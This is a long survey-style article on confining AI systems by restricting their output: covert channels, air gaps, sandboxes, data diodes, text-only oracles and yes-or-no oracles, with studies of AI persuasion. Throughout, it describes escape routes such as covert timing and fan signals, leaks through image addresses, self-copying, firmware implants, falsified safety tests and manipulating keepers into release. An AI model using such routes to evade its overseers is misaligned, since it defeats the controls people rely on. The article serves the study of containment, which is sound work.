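# Restricting the output channels of a confined AI

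## What confining an AI means and how its output is measured

Confining an AI means running it so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have chosen. This is also called boxing or containment, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) use all three terms in their guidelines for building such enclosures. Confinement appeals to people who expect to build a system more capable than they are, with goals they cannot vouch for. They want its answers without giving it the means to act. The restrictions they have proposed range from cutting every network link to accepting only a yes or no from the AI. Each restriction prevents some kinds of harm but also some useful work, and the balance between the two differs greatly from one restriction to the next.

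### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, posed the confinement problem for ordinary software before any AI needed confining. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service's owner needs a copy of the bill but must not learn the data. Lampson asked how to stop any service, even one written to betray its customer, from passing the data to its owner.

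The service can leak data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file that its owner collects later or keeping it in memory until the owner calls. It can also use parts of the machine that weren't designed to carry messages. For example, if the operating system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the service can signal by opening and closing a file. The owner's program tries to open the same file, and success or failure stands for a 0 or a 1. The service can send a stream of any length by using two more files as clocks, so that each side can tell when the other has finished. It can also switch between heavy and light computing while a second program measures how fast the machine responds. That signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can make it reliable however small the effect, as long as it isn't zero.

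Lampson sorted the routes by which a confined program can leak information into storage that outsiders can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not meant to carry information at all. For AI, the useful distinction is between the channel the keepers intended and side channels, which are output channels nobody intended, such as timing, heat or power use. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Intended channels and side channels both count as output channels because the AI's choices can affect the world outside the box through either.

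The intended channel can leak too. A service that sets its own price can hide the customer's data in the last digits of the bill. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". To eliminate it, the customer must calculate the bill from published prices, and the service may only accept or refuse the job. Lampson called this masking. He extended it to covert channels by having the operating system slow the program down or add unnecessary disk reads until its visible behaviour matches what the customer specified. Where that takes too many resources, he suggested tolerating some leakage and capping its rate. Much of the later work on AI takes this approach.

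He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also did not promise that a confined program would be useful, since a program that works when free may fail under confinement. He dismissed the one simple rule that would be sufficient, forbidding the program to call on any other program, as "quite impractical".

### From programs to AI

A service can injure its customer by leaking data or by doing its job badly. Lampson dealt only with leaks, partly because bad work at least leaves the customer with wrong outputs as evidence. That evidence is less useful when the program is cleverer than the people reading its output, since they may never find out that the output was wrong. Lampson's service also needs an outside accomplice to receive the data, whereas an AI doesn't need one if the people who question it do what it suggests.

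The philosopher David Chalmers took up the AI version in 2010, while writing about the singularity, a hypothetical process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, so that people could study it before deciding whether to let it into their own. He gave up the strict form of this idea because people must observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe has already affected them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". Chalmers also wanted to stop information from leaking in, since an AI that has read about human psychology could work out how to get its observers to release it. He still thought the method was worth using on early systems, as a safer start than giving them bodies.

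Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, restated Chalmers's difficulty as the AI Confinement Problem, which generalises Lampson's confinement problem, and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure. He thought long-term confinement was unlikely to succeed but hoped to give researchers more time. By 2020 he was describing powerful AI systems as uncontainable. A later survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), also reports that confinement is not an ideal long-term solution.

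Most later proposals modify the oracle, an AI whose only permitted output is answers to questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The standard treatment, *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives two reasons to build one anyway. First, a good physical box prevents the many escapes that begin with access to machinery or a factory. Second, people with opposed politics and religions, who would never agree on the values of an AI that acts for itself, could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because accurate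 answers can still influence readers, depending on which truths the AI selects. The same paper acknowledges that even a tightly restricted oracle could steer human development through the content of its answers.

### Sending, knowing and wanting

Output restrictions are a form of capability control, which EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines as limiting what an AI can do. It contrasts this with motivation selection, which tries to shape what the AI wants. Confinement would be unnecessary if motivation selection worked perfectly, so output restrictions are for cases where it has failed or where nobody can tell whether it has worked.

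Limits on output also differ from limits on what the AI knows. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates limiting the input as less useful than limiting the output, and its reason still holds. The keepers can count the answers an AI could have sent, but not what it could infer from a question, because a better reasoner can extract more from the same words than they do without their noticing. A language model trained on a large part of the public internet has also already read a great deal about people.

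Another advantage of restricting output is that the keepers don't need to understand the program. Lampson observed that confinement is a constraint on how a program runs, not a property of the program. Computability theory limits what the keepers could learn by inspecting the program instead. *On Controllability of AI* reproduces a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. The proof does not rule out checking a particular program.

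### Counting output in bits

A limit on an AI's output can be stated in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two options, such as yes or no. A choice among N options carries at most log2 N bits, the power to which one must raise 2 to get N. Warren Weaver's introduction to Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives the example of a choice among 16 messages, which carries 4 bits because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The number of bits need not be whole, and an AI that may answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" sends up to about 1.58 bits each time. Bits from successive answers add up. In the parlour game Twenty Questions, the twenty yes-or-no answers can carry up to 20 bits, enough to single out one object among 1,048,576.

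Free text can carry far more information. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so each token can carry at most log2 100,277, or about 16.6 bits. Claude Opus, the large model in the paper's experiments, used an average of 195 tokens to answer a school arithmetic problem, which can carry up to about 3,200 bits. Its answers to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, averaged 1,083 tokens, or up to about 18,000 bits.

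Ordinary prose carries much less information than that ceiling allows, because each word is partly predictable from the words before it. Rinberg and colleagues cite work in which compressors built on language models use this predictability to shrink Wikipedia text to about a tenth of its size. The ceiling is still the right number to use for safety, because an AI trying to hide something doesn't have to write predictable prose.

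The count must also cover everything the AI controls, not just the words. If the AI can decline to answer, a yes-or-no channel has three options. If it can choose which of eight seconds to reply in, timing adds up to 3 bits per answer, which a keeper who reads only the text will miss.

Even a correct count of leaked bits does not measure harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, returns to Lampson's service and supposes that the service and its owner can each reason about what the other would look for. An ordinary program does not single out damaging facts from the rest of the customer's record. A strategic one can use its single bit to reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and if that fact is the obvious choice for both sides, it needs no extra bits to explain what the bit refers to. Schroeder de Witt concludes that a ceiling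 on leakage limits harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two sides cannot settle on the same damaging fact, or the channel is too small to carry that fact. An ordinary ceiling often still works when the damage requires leaking many bits.

Schroeder de Witt writes about secrets, but the point also applies to an oracle. It requires even less there, because the keepers decided what "yes" would mean when they wrote the question.

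### The harms a restriction might prevent

Four kinds of harm recur in the literature, and they need very different amounts of output.

An AI might copy itself to machines its operators do not control and run there. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, lists copying itself onto the internet as something an AI under test could have an incentive to do. For a current language model, the copy would be a file of billions of numbers. The AI would need a channel with enough capacity to send that file, or a person willing to carry it out.

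A confined AI might supply instructions or code that do damage when somebody uses them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside. The output has to be long enough to hold the design, though a few hundred tokens are enough for a short program. The damage occurs only when someone builds the design or runs the code, so the AI's keepers can test it first, but their tests may miss a flaw hidden by an AI that is a better engineer than they are.

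The AI could instead manipulate the person reading its output, for example by promising an end to disease in return for a network connection or by exploiting rivalries among the staff. According to the companion paper, an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would probably take considerably longer to mount such an attack, but the paper does not claim that the attack would become impossible.

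Limiting the length of an AI's output cannot prevent the harm caused when people act on a false answer, because even a one-bit answer can be false. If engineers ask whether a reactor design is safe, a false "yes" could lead them to build a dangerous reactor. Protection against this has to come from checking the answer or from removing the AI's reason to lie.

The companion paper also mentions that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. Output restrictions do little to prevent this except by making the oracle less useful.

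### What survives

A machine that sends nothing out avoids all four harms but cannot help anyone. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formally defines a contained machine as one that neither encodes nor leaks classified information. If everything about the real world counts as classified, such a machine cannot help with any real-world problem. Comparing restrictions therefore requires measuring the work a machine can still do under each one. Three measures are needed because a restriction can leave one unchanged and sharply lower another.

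Restricting an AI's output limits the questions its keepers can ask. The answer to "Which of these 32 compounds binds most tightly to the protein?" fits into 5 bits, but the answer to "Design a compound that binds to the protein" does not, unless somebody first breaks the task into a series of smaller choices.

Another measure is how accurate the answers stay. Rinberg and colleagues, for instance, let a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions. They report how many of its initial wrong answers the small model then corrects. Such a score shows how much of the stronger model's ability passes through a narrow channel, which the number of bits alone cannot show.

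The last is the time and labour required. An AI limited to yes or no needs ten rounds to convey a probability to three decimal places, which has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits. According to the companion paper, a richer answer gives the AI more room for a hidden message but saves the keepers some follow-up questions. Lists also take labour, because somebody has to draw up a list of 32 compounds before an AI can pick one. A chemist who can write a list that is sure to contain a good compound has already done much of the work of finding one.

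## Air-gapped hardware

The simplest way to restrict an AI's output is to run it on computers that have no link to any others. Security engineers call this an air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. It gives the example of a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

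A reader could take "no physical connection" to rule out only cables. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) responded to a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to the definition, and expected that nobody could overcome a true air gap without physically handling the equipment. A computer whose wireless card is only switched off in software fails that test, because software could switch the card back on.

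### Sandboxes, firewalls and one-way links

Engineers also isolate programs with sandboxes, firewalls and one-way links, none of which is an air gap. The US standards institute NIST defines all three. Its *Sandbox* entry describes a controlled environment that blocks an untrusted program from any part of the system it has no permission to use, usually including the files and the network. The machine running the sandbox may well be online, in which case only software separates the program from the internet.

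A firewall, as NIST defines it, controls traffic between networks or machines with different levels of security. It is useful only where a link exists, and its protection depends on people writing its rules correctly.

A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes a version whose hardware physically cannot send anything back, so no software flaw can reverse the flow. Governments use diodes to let a secret network receive data from a less secret one.

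A diode that points inward lets a confined AI receive news, papers and software but not send anything over that link. If the diode points outward, the AI can send as much as the link will carry but never gets a reply. The lack of replies would make most remote break-ins very hard, since an intruder usually needs to see how the target responds. A facility that wants traffic both ways needs separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, as the New Zealand intelligence agency GCSB notes in its security manual. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions amount to a two-way connection, so any remaining safety comes from the filters on each path.

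### Why disconnect the hardware

Software isolation is cheaper and more convenient than an air gap, but it has a poor security record. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws for the main sandboxing products. Researchers had discovered critical flaws in every product they checked within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably fix all the flaws that people can find, but saw no reason to expect the fixed software to hold against an AI smarter than people.

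The software around current AI agents has not done much better. An agent is a program in which a language model calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agents and found that several of their protections failed even against a modestly skilled attacker. All four, for example, enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages, so no barrier separated the part most exposed to attack from the part meant to contain it. Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of these flaws, but not all.

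AI models have become much better at breaking into computer networks. In April 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were compromising the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

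An agent that loses its network tools may still reach the network through a shell, a general tool that runs whatever command the agent types. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had a commercial coding agent list its 143 tools and sort their effects into ten kinds, such as writing a file or reaching the network. Takashita then worked out what would happen if an operator removed every tool with a given effect except the shell. Five of the ten effects, including network access, would still be available through the shell. The count is rough because the agent did the sorting itself, from the tools' own descriptions. But the problem is general, and an air gap avoids it by leaving no network connection for any command to use.

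An air gap removes the AI's live access to other machines. Unless someone makes a connection for it, the AI cannot copy itself over the internet, break into a bank's computers or rent a server, however good it is at hacking.

### What an air gap leaves

Babcock and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI being tested in laboratories, where staff can physically disconnect the machines from the internet. They argued that an air gap would not be enough because it does not protect the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware from the AI being tested. For example, an AI could take over the computer it runs on and falsify its own safety results. Even if the air gap had worked until then, the staff would conclude that the AI was safe and connect it to the internet themselves.

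They therefore treat physical isolation as one of five kinds of barrier and recommend combining as many kinds as is practical. The other four are programming languages that prevent a program from introducing new code, operating-system features that disable functions a program does not need, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time. They want the barriers layered so that the AI must break all the inner ones before it can attack an outer one. Alarms in the outer layers would detect the first break and let the developers shut the system down before the AI could exploit it.

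A large AI complicates this design because it needs many computers. Babcock and colleagues pictured a cluster in one data centre, with its machines connected to each other but not to the internet. Each machine would run the AI with few privileges, alongside a trusted enforcement program with high privileges. Graphics processors are a weak point, since their drivers are very complicated and need direct access to the hardware. If the AI escapes from one machine's sandbox, an air gap around the cluster doesn't stop it from spreading to the other machines.

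People can also defeat an air gap. An employee might deliberately release the AI for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype is likely to attract spies. Babcock and colleagues also worried that someone might release the AI unknowingly, through an act as harmless-looking as plugging something in. In their view, a laboratory can screen and train the few people who need to deal with the AI directly, which a large company cannot do for its whole workforce. Those few people would still be exposed to whatever persuasion the AI could manage, because an air gap has no effect on what they read on the screen.

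Hardware and software cross the gap in both directions. Every processor and program inside came from outside, possibly with flaws or hidden functions. Equipment also leaves for repair or resale, and Babcock and colleagues thought an unsafe AI might hide dormant copies of itself in a device's firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Code the AI writes may leave too, if the laboratory intends it for use elsewhere. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software or components that other people will install, so a person could carry the infected code across the gap and run it.

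Computers give off sound, heat, light and radio waves, and researchers have shown in laboratories that an isolated machine can leak data through them, usually slowly. At 100 bits per second, a model file of a trillion bytes would take about 2,500 years to send, while a message of 100 characters would take 8 seconds. Slow emissions are therefore a poor way for an AI to copy itself, but they could be enough to leak a password or a short instruction if someone nearby is set up to receive it.

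Even a well-isolated machine can hold clues about the people who run it. In April 2026, AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. An air gap would not have stopped the agent from using any clues that were already inside the sandbox.

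### Connections that exist only some of the time

Storage media that people carry are the most obvious route across an air gap, and Takashita treats them as one case of a more general problem. Takashita's main argument is that when a network's links change over time, a defender who inspects it at one moment can badly misjudge what is connected.

A network whose links change over time can look divided at one step and still let a program cross it by the next. Suppose a network has four computers. At even-numbered steps, computer 0 has a link to 1, and 2 has a link to 3. At odd-numbered steps, the links run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. Someone who inspects the network at an even-numbered step will see 0 and 1 separated from 2 and 3, but a program on computer 0 can move to 1 at that step and to 3 at the next. In Takashita's simulation of a similar network with 16,384 computers, no link joined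 the two halves at 13 of every 14 steps. A program that spread over every available link still reached 99% of the computers in 14 steps, and a defender would have needed to block 8,192 links permanently to keep the halves apart.

Takashita describes such a boundary with two sets of connections. Those in A are always live, while those in R are live only at one point in a repeating cycle of length T. An inspection at a random moment will usually find only the connections in A, but keeping the two sides apart permanently means blocking those in R as well.

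Takashita then applies the same description to air gaps, by reasoning rather than by measuring a real one. At an air gap, A is empty, R consists of the disks and other media that people carry across, and T is the time between transfers. If laboratory staff carry in five drives on one day in every 30, an inspector who arrives on a random day has a 29 in 30 chance of finding no connection. The inspector would report this correctly but miss the five drives, which are the actual risk. Watching for a whole week raises the chance of seeing the transfer only to 7 in 30, or about 23%. Takashita's example of a real failure is Stuxnet, malware that reached an isolated target network on removable media.

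The remedy is to inspect each item as it crosses, because a check before the drive arrives or after a computer has read it takes just as much work and stops nothing. In the example, the staff would make five inspections every 30 days, an average of one every six days. Takashita points out that they can inspect less often by making fewer transfers. The staff carry the media themselves, so they can choose the schedule, which is an advantage over defending a network that changes on its own.

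This only works if the list of media is complete. Takashita wants any route that isn't on the list to count as an error, and tested a version of this rule on a trading program. The program's existing check, which searched its code for forbidden names, caught two of eight security holes that Takashita had planted. A tool that traced every path the code could take, and refused to run if it found a destination missing from its list, caught all eight. Takashita wrote both the program and the tool, so other people's software might be harder to check. The tool also missed some routes when Takashita first tried it on a second program.

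The argument against trusting a single inspection is sound and needs no experiment, because it follows from counting. The advice about the schedule is weaker, because Takashita counts connections but ignores how much data each one can carry. If the laboratory switches from monthly to yearly transfers but moves twelve times as much data each time, it has fewer drives to inspect but just as much data in which something could be hidden. Longer intervals reduce the risk only if less data crosses in total or if the staff use the time they save to inspect more carefully.

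The model also depends on inspection working, which is plausible when checking an incoming drive for known malware, but much less so when checking a design or program written by an AI that is a better engineer than the inspector. If staff sit at the AI's terminal every day, they are a live connection throughout working hours, so Takashita's A is no longer empty even though the machine has no network link.

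### The work that survives

An air gap restricts the route that output takes but not its content, so it allows more useful work than most output restrictions do. The model can still prove theorems, write and run code, and analyse any documents that people bring in, with answers of any length. People can also still test it for safety, which matters because *The AGI Containment Problem* predicts that careful early teams will test their systems heavily before using them. The model's answers should be less accurate only when they depend on something outside the gap.

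Many questions do depend on something outside. An isolated model cannot search the web, check today's prices or read a paper that came out after the last transfer. Its operators also have to own or rent enough hardware to run it inside the gap, since they cannot send their questions to a model in someone else's data centre. (A data centre that stays connected can cap how much data leaves instead.)

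Takashita's inventory gives a rough idea of what an agent would lose. Of its 143 tools, 40 made changes to an external service and 10 published to a public place. None of these would work across an air gap as they stand. Operators could replace some by running a copy of the service inside the air gap, such as a private server for storing code, but a private copy of a public website would be no use for publishing.

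Security updates are harder to do without, because Babcock and colleagues rely on software barriers inside the gap to protect the tests and the monitoring. Staff have to carry in every fix by hand, so a laboratory that makes transfers only once a year, to keep inspections few, may leave a known flaw in its sandbox for most of that year. Takashita's advice to lengthen the interval between transfers therefore conflicts with the advice to build in layers. A separate, faster route for security fixes would help, provided that staff inspect those transfers as strictly as the others.

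An air gap also delays work. If transfers are weekly, a programming project that turns out to need a missing software library on three separate occasions can take up to three weeks longer. Staff can avoid some of this delay by bringing in large collections of libraries and reference works at the start, though they then have more to inspect at once. Babcock and colleagues warned that a barrier that is usable only up to a point tempts researchers to break something critical to security to get past it. An air gap is very easy to break, since plugging in a phone to download a missing library connects the machine to the internet.

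## Text-only answers

Under a text-only restriction, a confined AI can affect the outside world only through people who read its answers and act on them. No machine outside the box executes its text automatically. The restriction works with or without an air gap, which stops the AI from reaching other machines on its own but doesn't stop staff from acting on its answers. A chatbot without tools already meets the restriction.

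A text-only model and an agent with tools might write the same command, such as one that deletes a folder. The agent's software runs the command at once and returns the result to the model, whereas under the text-only rule the command stays on the screen until somebody decides to copy it. Every effect on the outside world therefore needs a human decision and can't happen faster than people work. For example, the AI can't break into a thousand computers overnight unless somebody runs a program that does it on the AI's behalf.

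Small conveniences can break the text-only rule. Some chat programs automatically load a picture from any web address that appears in an answer. Since the AI chooses the address, it can hide information in it, and the program sends the request before anyone reads the answer. Passing the answers to a second program that has tools also breaks the rule. Keepers can still let the AI run code inside the box, because that changes nothing outside unless the box fails.

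### How much fits in an answer

The average Claude Opus answer to a competition mathematics problem is 1,083 tokens long. Text this long can carry up to about 18,000 bits, so an AI limited to that length could choose among about 2^18,000 different texts. After Rinberg and colleagues compressed such answers with a small language model, the answers still took up about 7% of that maximum, or roughly 1,300 bits.

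Opus's solutions to basic Python programming tasks averaged 164 tokens, so six of them would fit into one answer of 1,083 tokens. An answer of that length could instead hold about 800 words of English prose, enough for a detailed plan or a sustained argument. The channel is too narrow only for very large files. To send a trillion-byte copy of itself, a model would need about 445 million such answers, and somebody would have to collect and decode them all.

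Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show why the number of possible texts matters. They assume a perfect box, an oracle that gets its highest reward for escaping, and at least one possible output that would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises its reward will then choose such an output. The assumption that one exists is deliberately pessimistic, and nobody can verify it. It looks unlikely for most questions if the oracle can only answer "yes" or "no", but it is hard to dismiss if the oracle can choose from 2^18,000 texts.

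### When advice amounts to action

An AI that only writes text may still act on the world through its readers. The argument has three premises:

1. The AI's text recommends steps that would change something outside the box.
2. People carry out those steps.
3. They describe the results in their next question, and the AI uses the results to decide what to recommend next.

If all three hold, the AI chooses actions, learns their effects and chooses again. An agent does the same, but it acts through tools instead of people.

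The cryptographer Wei Dai took this to its limit in a 2019 contest. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Thinking Inside the Box*, had offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask two restricted kinds of oracle. Dai's entry in *Contest*, "Superintelligent Agents", has people ask the oracle what a committee would recommend doing next and then do whatever it predicts. The next step may be another question. For example, the committee might recommend asking what would happen if the next action were X, for several values of X, and then asking what the committee would choose if it knew all those predicted consequences. Through this series of predictions, the oracle and the committee compare options, pick one and carry it out.

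Another entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict the most useful message that the entrant would want to send back from a week in the future. Dai replied that this was much the same idea as "Superintelligent Agents", because the message could recommend an action. The only difference Dai saw was that "Superintelligent Agents" connected the oracle's output directly to effectors (devices that act on the world) instead of passing it through a person, so that it could act faster.

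Dai's entry is about an oracle that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it would gain nothing by manipulating its readers. If people obeyed the oracle, they and it would still form an agent together. People who obey an AI's advice therefore turn its text into action, whatever its goals. Those actions are harmful only if the AI also recommends bad steps, either by mistake or because its goals differ from its keepers'.

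Asking the AI only for facts does not reliably avoid the first premise, since anyone who asks which of two suppliers is more reliable probably intends to hire the one it names. Withholding results from the AI helps more because it removes the third premise. The AI then has to write its whole plan in advance and can't adjust it when something unexpected happens. But a short plan may not need adjusting, so much depends on how readily people follow the AI's written instructions.

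### Three kinds of reader

Some chatbot users come close to following advice every time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. The users appeared to send these with little or no change and came straight back for the next instruction, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. All three premises seem to hold in these conversations. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs. Severe cases of the patterns the study looked for occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

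A reader who follows advice only sometimes is much better protected against plans that need several steps than against plans that need a single harmful act. Suppose the reader carries out each recommendation with a probability of one half, independently of the others. A five-step plan then has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding. But if the AI needs just one harmful act, it can keep suggesting it in different forms. Even a reader who follows only one suggestion in ten has an 88% chance of complying at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). Real decisions are not independent, however. A person who has finished four steps of a plan will probably do the fifth, and one who has refused a suggestion twice may become suspicious. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people became slightly more likely to follow a chatbot's advice from one session to the next.

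Checking an answer before acting on it is much safer if the check can catch its errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model that argued for an answer the experimenters had chosen. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%.

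In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues warned people that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. Even those who noticed many errors couldn't tell what caused them. People with the always-wrong model rated two explanations almost equally on a seven-point scale, with honest mistakes at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9.

Keepers can check a program by running it on test data, or a calculation by repeating it. They can't quickly check advice about a company's next ten years. In such cases they judge the AI's argument by how convincing it sounds.

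### Experiments on persuasion by text

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for political positions in text conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK. The typical set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. If the same ratio held for a confined AI, limiting it to one short answer, with no further exchange, would remove about a third of the effect.

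In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

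In another experiment, the same team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its average message fell from 294 words to 55, and it waited about 92 seconds before replying instead of less than one. Its persuasive effect dropped from about 14 points to about 10, level with debaters who had practised against the AI. The shorter messages had less than a fifth of the original capacity in bits but kept about 70% of the effect. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their contributions. The result suggests that moderate limits on length would only reduce an AI's persuasiveness to that of a very good human persuader.

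The second premise requires people to act, not just change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people in total. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition also takes little effort and carries little risk, so the result is weaker evidence of whether someone would break a laboratory's rules.

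Effects on opinion mostly fade. When the team that tested the debaters contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Advice about a person's own affairs can also have lasting effects. In the healthcare experiment *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients who had access to a chatbot around a clinic visit still differed from other patients in the tests they received three to six months later, possibly because some kept consulting other AI tools. But people don't defer to AI on everything. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people received an AI recommendation for investing a pension. Those who started further from it than others mostly stayed further from it, suggesting that many gave it little weight. Adding a rationale made no measurable difference.

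Armstrong and O'Rourke also report that in informal role-plays, where one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it, the AI player won surprisingly often. There were few of these "AI-box" games, and the players did not publish what they said, so the results are weak evidence about people and even weaker evidence about AI.

These results don't show what a far more capable AI could do. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion. If each further tenfold increase added the same amount, a thousandfold increase would add fewer than five points. But the trend was unreliable among models that companies had refined with their own training methods, and two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. New training methods could therefore matter more than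 size, and nobody can predict their effect from the existing trend. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that there may be hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

The experiments on opinion measured average changes among paid strangers, usually after a conversation of 9 to 14 minutes, whereas a confined AI might talk to the same few people for months and would need only one of them to give in once. Its keepers would have the advantage of knowing that it might be trying to manipulate them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. That protection may be weaker when the keepers have asked for the AI's advice and most of it has turned out well.

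### Working without tools

A text-only AI can do almost all the question answering, drafting and analysis that people want from a chatbot. According to usage figures cited by Jones and colleagues, most messages to ChatGPT are requests for information or practical guidance. A text-only AI can also analyse any data that people paste in and write programs for them to run. Like a model behind an air gap, it cannot search the web, but it can test code inside the box if its operators allow it.

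The restriction is a much greater handicap when a task needs many quick actions, each depending on the result of the last. Suppose fixing a fault in a company's live software takes 200 rounds of running a command and reading the result. An agent that needs ten seconds per round finishes in 33 minutes. If a programmer has to copy each command, run it and paste back the result, each round takes three minutes and the job takes ten hours. Defending a network against an attack that unfolds in seconds would be impossible at this speed.

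The programmer can save time by copying commands without reading them. But this removes the human decision that the restriction depends on, even though the AI still produces only text.

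## Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers

A low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short list its keepers wrote in advance, and it can't add an explanation. The list might be "yes" and "no", or 1,000 companies, in which case each answer carries at most about 10 bits. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) includes yes-or-no answers among the proposed controls on a superintelligent oracle, as a way to stop it from manipulating its user.

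### Leaving the dangerous message off the list

The design follows from Armstrong and O'Rorke's pessimistic assumption about text, that some message would get the AI released and the AI will send it whenever it can. The keepers must therefore make sure that it can't. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) turns this into a cryptography puzzle. Alice questions the oracle, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees every answer. A secret key K stands for the argument that would persuade Alice to open the box. The oracle gets its maximum reward if Eve learns K, which it can achieve if K fits through the channel. Eve represents Alice after she has read the argument, but replacing persuasion with a key means that nobody has to estimate how persuasive the AI is.

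Alice therefore gives the oracle a list L of allowed answers. If K is 6 bits long, there are 64 possible keys, and a list of fewer than 32 answers cannot identify the right one. Armstrong assumes that a poor guess is no use to Eve. The oracle also gets all its reward within one episode, so it gains nothing by sending part of the key now and the rest in a later session.

Alice doesn't know how long K is. Armstrong thinks a very short message might be enough if the box is badly built, and a huge one might be necessary if the AI has to persuade many sceptical outsiders who each have a veto. A short list of allowed answers helps because it will probably leave out a dangerous answer that nobody has recognised. Suppose an oracle forecasts a temperature between −5 and 5 degrees, and the answer "2.5" would somehow lead its keeper to release it. A list of the 11 whole numbers leaves that answer out.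 Allowing one decimal place gives 101 answers, including 2.5, and the oracle would then forecast 2.5 degrees whatever the real temperature.

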